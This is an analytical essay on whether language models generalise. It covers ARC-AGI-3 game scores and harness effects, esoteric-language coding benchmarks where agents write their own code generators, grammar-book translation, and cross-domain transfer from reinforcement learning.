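ARC Prize designed version 3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The prompt includes an instruction to win the game but no explanation of the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to discover that a bucket can turn and pour paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a picture shown in the corner.

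Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. The designers excluded words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

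Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models over the internet and another 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules, so they are out-of-distribution relative to the public set.

This design suits the recombination view, because objects, barriers, gravity and symmetry are all familiar and the designers intended the difficulty to come from combining them. A model that succeeds has learned which familiar parts a new game uses and how they fit together. This is more than Skill-Mix required, because the model has to find the parts itself. However, the test doesn't establish whether the model could learn a rule with no familiar parts.

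### Scoring and the human baseline

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Thinking is free, and only actions that affect the game count. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model completes it in a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the level score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Without the square it would be 10%. ARC Prize chose the square to penalize models that try everything until something works. In practice, it also stops a model that has used five times the human baseline for a level, so the lowest score for a completed level in an official run is about 4%, and a model that would have needed 100 actions gets zero.

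Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. The total score is the average of the scores for all games.

Reports disagree about whose performance sets h. The Decoder, a news site, described it as the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, which was the rule at launch. ARC Prize then noticed that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest route out of reach, and a baseline close to the best performance heavily penalized that choice. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player on each level. The April 2026 revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines the baseline more exactly, as the upper median among people who completed the level. With either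 four or five such people, this is the person who took the third-fewest actions. *VISTA* (2026), a later study using the games, gives the same definition. ARC Prize estimated that this change, together with a higher cap on level scores, raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The second-best player is therefore no longer the baseline, but the current baseline still leaves out everyone who failed the level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. Its published counts for the public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. ARC Prize paid members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco, where they had at most 30 minutes per game.

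The forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", and argued that the rules guarantee a high human score while penalizing anything below it. The criticism of the headline comparison is fair, since OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That is still far above what the best models scored at launch.

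### What the harness preserves

The table shows how scores changed between March and September 2026. The harness and the set of games affect scores as much as the choice of model does.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
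| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated its low scores and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used what the company calls compaction, summarizing old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games almost tripled, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

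According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific features to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish results both with and without these features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

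With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model that does not reason in private puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

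The Standard figures are the right ones for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. But the Provider Adapter seems the better test of whether a model can learn new rules. It contains no information about the games, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would also learn slowly.

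Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search its history, and raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

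The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites this pair as evidence that harnesses built for familiar games don't help with unfamiliar ones. The example is less clear, because neither game was among the three the builders worked on. BP35 is also harder for people, with two of 14 players finishing it, compared with six of 12 for TR87. Given the right strategy, Opus 4.6 could perceive and play at least one of these games, so its score of zero did not come from an inability to read the grid. ARC Prize distrusts specially built harnesses because some of the intelligence in a result like this may be the builder's. The same doubt applies to Nvidia's harness, which according to TNW took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

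### How models play

Scores alone do not show what a model learned, but ARC Prize also records each action and any reasoning the model makes available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools did the first pass, and a person checked the findings.

The models' most common failure was noticing what a key did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew within six steps that one key turned the container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never connected this with the picture in the corner. The models also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. The coverage view predicts mistakes like this, where a superficial resemblance to a training example determines the response.

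A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required the player to push objects and match shapes, and the model never recovered.

The harness may be responsible for some of this. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognized a mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of using it. ARC Prize interpreted this as a failure to commit to a theory. But OpenAI later found that its models were losing their reasoning after every action, which might well make a model keep returning to questions it had already answered.

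GPT-6 Astra instead described each game in a compact notation that it devised as it played. A note such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and the direction the player is facing. Other notes listed what each control did or gave a sequence of changes to make to moving parts. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and held more information. Once it had written the rules in this form, the model could plan several moves ahead instead of trying them out.

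In a separate test, Astra used a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. This test shows the model building a theory of the game and checking it, but it is not a fair comparison with people in the human study, who had no such tools or even a notepad.

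With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had instead expected a lasting gap in action efficiency, with models needing much more exploration than people even when they eventually won.

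### What Astra's score shows

ARC Prize described Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not call it artificial general intelligence. One reason it gave was that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal that the designers chose. A new job or an open research problem has neither property. A player can also experiment with little risk in these games, since a mistake usually means losing a few actions or restarting.

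Chollet reviewed that post before publication and was the benchmark designer for the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which took a position close to the coverage view. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a domain only if their base model already contains enough knowledge of it and the domain supplies an exact check on answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. Astra's result is some evidence against this position, because ARC Prize built the private games so that knowledge of existing games would help little. But the games supply an exact check, since each level ends when the player wins. A developer could therefore generate thousands of similar games and use them for reinforcement learning, as the paper anticipated.

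ARC Prize tries to limit official scores to models that have not had special preparation, but it cannot inspect their training data. It did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. By September, developers had had six months to study the 25 public games, and ARC Prize had released 342 recordings of people playing them. The semi-private games also pass through the companies' servers during testing, and ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk that they could leak. The near-zero scores at launch come closer to testing what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization than the September scores do, because ARC Prize had released only three public games before launch, in a July 2025 preview.

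Training on similar games might teach a model rules that reappear in the test, or it might make the model better at learning new rules. An experiment with a small network partly separates these two effects. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people playing some of the public games to train a 35-million-parameter network to predict the next picture from the last three pictures and actions. They then had it follow recordings of games left out of its training, and scored it only on the cells that a rule changed. They took the rules from the game programs and tracked 69 of them across 20 games.

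| Version of the network | Accuracy on changed cells |
|---|---|
| Trained on other games, then fixed | 18.4% |
| No earlier training, updated during play | 35.0% |
| Trained on other games, updated during play | 69.1% |

The fixed network's results show that little of what it learned from other games applied directly to the new ones. Yet the same training almost doubled accuracy when the network could also learn during play. The first time a rule came into effect in a new game, the updated network predicted only 3.7% of the changed cells correctly, so most of its later success came from learning within the game. That learning was still slow, as about half the rules had to occur up to 80 times before the network could predict their effects reliably, and it never reliably predicted the effects of one rule in five.

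The network is not a language model, and it learned by changing its weights, whereas Astra's stay fixed during a game. The result still shows that training on similar games and learning new rules can both be part of the explanation. If OpenAI trained Astra on many games, the training may have taught it how to explore and test ideas, which would be transfer within a family of games. That would not show whether the benefit extends to tasks that are not games.

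### People and models on the same new games

Comparing models with human learners can show whether they approach a new game as people do. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used data from 32 adults who learned simple video games while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Coloured squares represented the objects, so players had to learn by trial which were keys, goals or enemies. The researchers gave 12 of these games to eight reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek. The models received the colours and positions as text and could read their own earlier reasoning.

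Most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Networks that learned each game from scratch by reinforcement learning needed orders of magnitude more. Since the language models had no training on the individual games and their weights did not change, they must have adapted something useful from their earlier training to each game's rules. But this measure covers only levels the player won, so it favors a model that wins only easy ones.

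Overall, people solved 75% of the levels they played, and the models solved between 11% and 65%. These figures are not strictly comparable because people had 60 seconds per level and then moved on, whereas a model had a limited number of steps and had to win a level twice in a row before advancing. The models' prompt also included general hints about such games and how to discover their rules.

People and models differed most clearly after their first win. People typically took 32 steps to win the same level again, far fewer than the first time. The models typically took between 45 and 88, mainly because some of them repeated their entire first winning route, including detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. Smaller models sometimes did this when other characters had moved and the old route no longer made sense. Larger Qwen models repeated routes less, and DeepSeek's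 models almost never did, so this does not seem to be a general limit on language models.

The brain recordings have limited relevance to transfer. Botos and colleagues fed the models what each person had seen and used the models' internal activity to predict the person's brain activity. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best models, against less than 0.015 for the best network trained on the games alone. Removing 90% of the earlier history from the model's input made almost no difference, and neither did adding hints to the prompt. Removing the history, at least, should have weakened the correlation if it reflected what the model had learned about the game. The researchers conclude that the correlation reflects how the models represent the current state of the game rather than how they learn or plan.

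The researchers also could not control for what the models had read. Some of the games resemble well-known ones, such as Zelda and Lemmings. People and models both did well on the Zelda-like game, but the models remained far behind people on the Lemmings-like one, so resembling a famous game was not enough for the models to do well.

### A more decisive test

OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and players had written a great deal about the first one.

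In a stronger test, an independent group would choose and build a new type of game only after a model had been frozen. Developers would not know in advance whether the games would involve grids, written negotiation or something else. The group would keep its games off the developers' servers until the test. Models from before and after Astra could play with the same memory, to separate improvements in the models from improvements in the harness. People would play under the same conditions, and the results would include those who failed.

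Astra's advantage over earlier models should mostly disappear when the format changes if targeted training explains its score, but persist if Astra has become better at learning rules in general. Testing whether it can do more than recombine familiar ideas about objects and space would require some games whose rules do not reduce to those ideas. Designers may find it hard to invent such rules that people can still learn.

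Onoda and colleagues' method could make the results easier to interpret. If a language model had to predict the effect of each action before seeing it, its accuracy the first time a rule applied would measure its prior knowledge or ability to guess, and its improvement over later occurrences would show how fast it learned. A developer could also train two copies of a model, one with game environments and one without, and compare both measures on the new games.

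## Working in languages with little training data

The rules of an obscure programming language are public and fit into a prompt, so a model doesn't have to discover them as it would in a new game, but it has been trained on few programs that follow them. The strongest models get around this shortage by writing a program in Python, which they handle very well, that generates the code in the obscure language. It is debatable whether this counts as transfer, since it turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

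### Five obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), released by the research group Lossfunk in March 2026, tests whether models can solve 80 short programming problems in five languages designed to be odd rather than useful. Brainfuck has only eight commands. Befunge-98 lays its commands out on a grid and can run through them in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. All five can express any computation that Python can, but they are much less common. In May 2026, 684,596 public GitHub repositories had the Python tag, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

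These two programs print the letter A:

```
Python       print("A")
Brainfuck    ++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, which all start at zero. The first eight plus signs set the first cell to 8. The commands in brackets repeat until the first cell reaches zero. Each time, they move one cell to the right, add 8, move back and subtract 1, so the second cell ends up holding 64. The last three commands move to the second cell, add 1 to make 65, which is the code for A, and print it.

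Even adding two numbers takes a long program. The input 12 arrives as two characters with the codes 49 and 50, and a cell can't hold a number above 255, so the program has to add digit by digit and carry.

The models received documentation for the language and a description of each problem. A problem counted as solved only if the model's program passed all six tests. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. In the obscure languages, scores ranged from 0% to 11.2%, and no model solved anything above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 5.0% to 8.8%. Its best result, 11.2%, came when it could revise a failed program up to five times and was shown what had gone wrong each time.

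An abstract for the conference version of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that in-context learning mainly activates what a model learned in training. The small gain from examples is weak evidence for this, because models were given only three example programs and the scoring hides partial progress. An earlier study of other obscure languages, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), found a larger effect. According to Sharma and Chopra, prompting with examples raised accuracy in the language Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the gain to Pyth's resemblance to Python.

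Sharma and Chopra blame the low scores mainly on scarce training data. They argue that difficulty alone can't be the cause, since models now solve olympiad mathematics. But they acknowledge that the languages are also hard by design, and they did not test people on them. Their repository counts also do not match the results closely. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, even though Befunge-98 had only 86 repositories. They also report that models mostly write invalid code in the scarcest languages, and valid code with faulty logic in the others. They place Whitespace among the scarcest, although it had more repositories (125) than Befunge-98. They accept that establishing the cause would require an artificial language whose frequency in the training data an experimenter could vary.

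### The same problems with tools

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. Coding agents are models in software that lets them edit files and run programs. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs on its own inputs without limit, and could submit up to three solutions to each problem. After each submission, it saw its results on the six hidden tests, but not the tests themselves. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

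| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

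Two repeat sessions for each entry changed the count by at most two problems. The Kimi row is less certain than the others because the paper's settings list the identifier of a different model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

The same agents score much closer together in familiar languages. Their scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from Python projects, whereas their averages here span 88 points.

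### Programs that write programs

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library to generate Brainfuck code, an approach Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

The library records which memory cell the program has reached, so the agent no longer has to count arrows. Here is a simplified version of one routine, which adds the contents of one cell to another:

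```
def add_into(source, target):
    go_to(source); write("[-")
    go_to(target); write("+")
    go_to(source); write("]")
```

The `go_to` function works out the number of arrows needed. With the pointer at cell 0, `add_into(0, 3)` produces `[->>>+<<<]`, which moves 1 from cell 0 to cell 3 until cell 0 reaches zero. If the agent later decides to keep the total in cell 7, it changes one number and Python rewrites the arrows.

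Opus used routines like this to build larger ones. It reserved a cell for each decimal digit and another for the sign, then wrote routines to add with carrying, compare two numbers and print the result. It could then write the solution in Python, run it to get the Brainfuck code, and test that code in the interpreter. When a test failed, it corrected the Python and generated the code again. The new program for adding two integers had 24,500 characters and passed every hidden test.

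Opus kept the library for later problems. In a separate session with looser rules, it had to compute the least common multiple of two numbers and planned to combine its existing routines for multiplication and the greatest common divisor with a new one for division. The recombination view predicts this kind of success.

The instructions did not suggest writing a generator. GPT-5.4 also wrote one, with a similar structure.

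### Removing the generator and passing it on

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues barred the two strongest agents from using them, so the agents had to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues report in an online summary that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare. The generators did not have to be in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust ones, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

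The researchers enforced the ban on generating code by taking away the command line, so the agents also couldn't use scripts for things like checking a calculation. That loss may account for some of the drop.

The researchers also tried to pass the strategy to weaker agents. In some sessions, they gave the agents written advice to build a generator, store numbers as decimal digits and test thoroughly. In others, they gave the same advice and working helper code, but no solved problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

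| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the code, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had without help. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the code but had trouble writing it themselves, and knowing the general idea made little difference. However, the Brainfuck code already handled decimal arithmetic and printing, which are among the hardest parts of these problems. It is unclear why GPT-5.4 mini improved so much in Befunge-98, because the only code supplied for that language was a simulator, and the agents could already run the official interpreter.

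More chances to test did not make up for Haiku's poor strategy. When the researchers varied the number of interpreter runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus solved more problems as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed close to its lowest score.

### What changed between the studies

It is tempting to compare 11% with 99.7% and credit the generators, but many conditions changed between the two studies.

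| Condition | EsoLang-Bench | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini, three Claude models |
| Languages | Five | Four (no Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow) |
| Software | Direct requests to the model, no tools | Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, with files and a command line |
| Running a program | Never, or after each attempt | Without limit |
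| Feedback on tests | None, or all inputs with expected and actual outputs | Results of the hidden tests only |
| Attempts that count | One, or one and up to five revisions | Up to three submissions |
| Memory | Each problem separate | One session for all 80, with files kept |
| Instructions | Documentation, and an order to output only code | A reference card, and orders to test and to use every submission |
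| Length of output | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Randomness setting | Low, except in the eight-attempt test | The software's default |
| Limit on a running program | 10 seconds, and 200,000 steps in Befunge-98 | 10 million steps |
| Visible characters in Whitespace | The interpreter rejects them | The instructions say it ignores them |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at the same very high reasoning effort. Its best EsoLang-Bench scores were 0% in Whitespace, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98. Unless OpenAI changed the model between the studies, training can't explain the rise to nearly 100%. The earlier scores therefore understate the model's ability, much as game scores do when a harness discards a model's reasoning.

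The generators can't be the whole explanation either. Without a generator, GPT-5.4 still solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most 5 in EsoLang-Bench. EsoLang-Bench had also given the model feedback, which revealed more about the tests than the agents learned. The remaining difference may come from unlimited practice runs, notes and code saved from earlier problems, or more room to work. The researchers did not vary these one at a time for GPT-5.4, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

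Tools alone were also not enough, as Kimi's scores in Shakespeare, Befunge-98 and Brainfuck rose by only a few points. The coding software probably matters little, because when the researchers ran Opus and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, the software they used for Kimi, neither lost more than two problems in Brainfuck or Befunge-98. The gap probably comes from differences between the models themselves, but the study doesn't show which part of their training produced those differences.

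### Does a detour through Python count?

A proponent of the coverage view could argue that GPT-5.4 never learned to program in Brainfuck. It solved the problems in Python and needed only a few short Brainfuck patterns, several of which were on the reference card. Programmers like to write Brainfuck compilers as an exercise, so the model's training data probably included some. When it had to write Brainfuck directly, it failed most of the problems, much as models that add well in base 10 have failed in base 9.

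But familiarity with Python doesn't explain why the agents differed so much. In EsoLang-Bench, Kimi K2.5 solved 98.8% of the problems in Python, yet the Kimi agent solved 5% of them in Brainfuck with the same tools as GPT-5.4. The strongest agents had to choose a workable way to represent numbers and find their own mistakes with little information about the tests. People also write compilers to avoid programming in a difficult language, and this is usually considered a good solution. On this reading, GPT-5.4 has a general ability to turn a new problem into one it can solve.

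A defender of the coverage view could reply that the stronger models may have had more training in building such tools. Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the training data, and they do not claim the four languages are out-of-distribution.

If training on Python makes a model better at solving problems in Brainfuck, that counts as transfer, even if the model still does badly when it writes Brainfuck directly. But neither study compared models trained with and without Python, so neither shows that training on Python helped.

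Going through Python worked because each language has exact rules, a Python program can apply those rules, and an interpreter immediately shows what the resulting code does. Such an ability should therefore help only on tasks with these features.

A better test would use a language invented after the model's training ended, as Sharma and colleagues propose. Experimenters could reject generated code but let agents keep the command line, which would separate the effect of the generator from the effect of losing other tools. They could also compare two invented languages of equal difficulty, only one of which resembles a common language. If an agent did equally well in both, similarity to its training data would be a less likely explanation for its performance.

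### Learning a human language from a book

Human languages, unlike programming languages, have no interpreter to check a model's output, and their rules have exceptions. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models had to translate using a few hundred pages of reference material written by linguists. The translations were scored from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

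In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested a grammar book's translated example sentences separately from its explanations of grammar. Almost all of the book's benefit for translation came from the examples, which suggests that the model learned little about translating from the description of the rules. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, and a conventional translation model fine-tuned on the examples did about as well as a language model given the whole book. Information about grammar was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

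The result fits the coverage view, since translating with the help of similar sentences requires much less of a model than applying a rule from its description. Similarly, Sonnet gained nothing in Brainfuck from written advice but a great deal from working code. Yet examples hardly helped in EsoLang-Bench. One likely reason is that the benchmark provided only three, far fewer than a grammar book contains. Another is that chrF gives credit for a partly correct translation, while a program with one wrong symbol usually fails.

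Linguistics puzzles test more directly whether a model can infer rules. The solver gets a few words or sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and has to work out how the language forms others. In a made-up example, if *kelo* means "house", *keloti* means "houses" and *sura* means "bird", then "birds" is probably *surati*. A model that already knows something about the language can skip this step, so *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja et al., 2025) changed the spelling in olympiad puzzles to make the language hard to recognize while keeping the reasoning the same. Scores fell, even for the best reasoning models tested. Some of the success on the original puzzles evidently came from prior knowledge, but the models still solved many of the altered ones, which is harder to explain by their having seen similar examples.

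These studies tested models older than GPT-5.4, and the models had to answer from the prompt alone. A test closer to the coding agents' work would let a model write its own translation program for Kalamang and check it against the example sentences in the book. The examples would expose rules that the model had misunderstood, much as a code interpreter exposes errors in a program, but they could not reveal mistakes in constructions that the book does not illustrate.

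## Whether reinforcement learning gains reach untrained domains

Reinforcement learning makes it practical to test transfer directly, which the studies of obscure programming languages did not do. An experimenter trains a base model on one domain and measures its scores on other domains before and after the training. If those scores rise by more than chance would explain, the training caused the rise.

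"Untrained" here means not included in the reinforcement learning. The base model's pretraining data almost certainly covered medicine, law and programming, so these experiments test whether gains from reinforcement learning extend to other domains already covered in pretraining.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems using two methods. The base model had not been fine-tuned for conversation. One method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The other was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

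| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
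| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, including MC-TACO, which covers common sense about time. Imitation worked nearly as well for competition mathematics but lowered scores on six of those eight tests. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 published models.

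*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* suggests that reinforcement learning does less damage because the model learns from text it produces itself, so its outputs change less. The ICML version attributes transfer to this feature, called on-policy training, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised examples.

Some of the gains depend heavily on how the base model was tested. A later study by Cheng and colleagues, described below, gave the same base model the same planning benchmark and measured 54.3% before mathematics training and 66.1% after. The two studies' scores after training are close, but the gain is 12 points in Cheng's study and 55 in the earlier one. A base model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the format the scoring software requires, and almost any kind of training could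 fix that.

This matters for the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarize transfer. For each group of tests, they average the relative gains, and then divide the result for the untrained group by the result for mathematics:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

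Scores rose from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench, a relative gain of 511%, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, a relative gain of 37%. Because the average is calculated from relative gains, ACPBench accounts for almost nine-tenths of the average gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. The LiveCodeBench result is better evidence of transfer because its gain, though smaller, is less doubtful.

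### Eighteen published models and three controlled runs

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They first compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The developers had disclosed their reinforcement learning data, so the researchers could sort 16 benchmarks into trained and untrained domains for each model. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, and questions that need knowledge of medicine, law, finance or general facts.

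On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the trained domains and fell by 3.19 in the others, but results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Absolute Zero project, trained on programming, gained 30.1 points in programming and lost 23.3 elsewhere. That loss alone would lower a simple average of 18 models by more than a point.

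Because published models differ in size, training method and starting point, Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and trained three copies with identical settings on 40,000 examples each. One copy received mathematics problems, another programming problems, and the third questions that require knowledge from other fields.

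Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance on the knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions improved mathematics and programming, but the gains transferred poorly between fields of knowledge. Hu and colleagues attribute this to differences in reasoning, since mathematics and programming proceed by exact steps, while a legal or financial question may require judgement about long documents and conflicting evidence. They report the same pattern with a different training algorithm, a second pass through the data and a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

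The two studies agree that mathematics training can improve programming, but they disagree more about other domains. The models' starting points may explain part of this difference. Most of the models in *Breaking Barriers* could already answer questions properly before reinforcement learning, so they had less to gain from learning how to respond. Huan and colleagues also found little improvement on questions that depend mainly on knowledge, with their model gaining only 2.6 points on the healthcare questions.

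### The same data with opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 problems, drawn from Huan and colleagues' mathematics collection. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base. The other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model that Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each run had 200 updates, and each update used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems.

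| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
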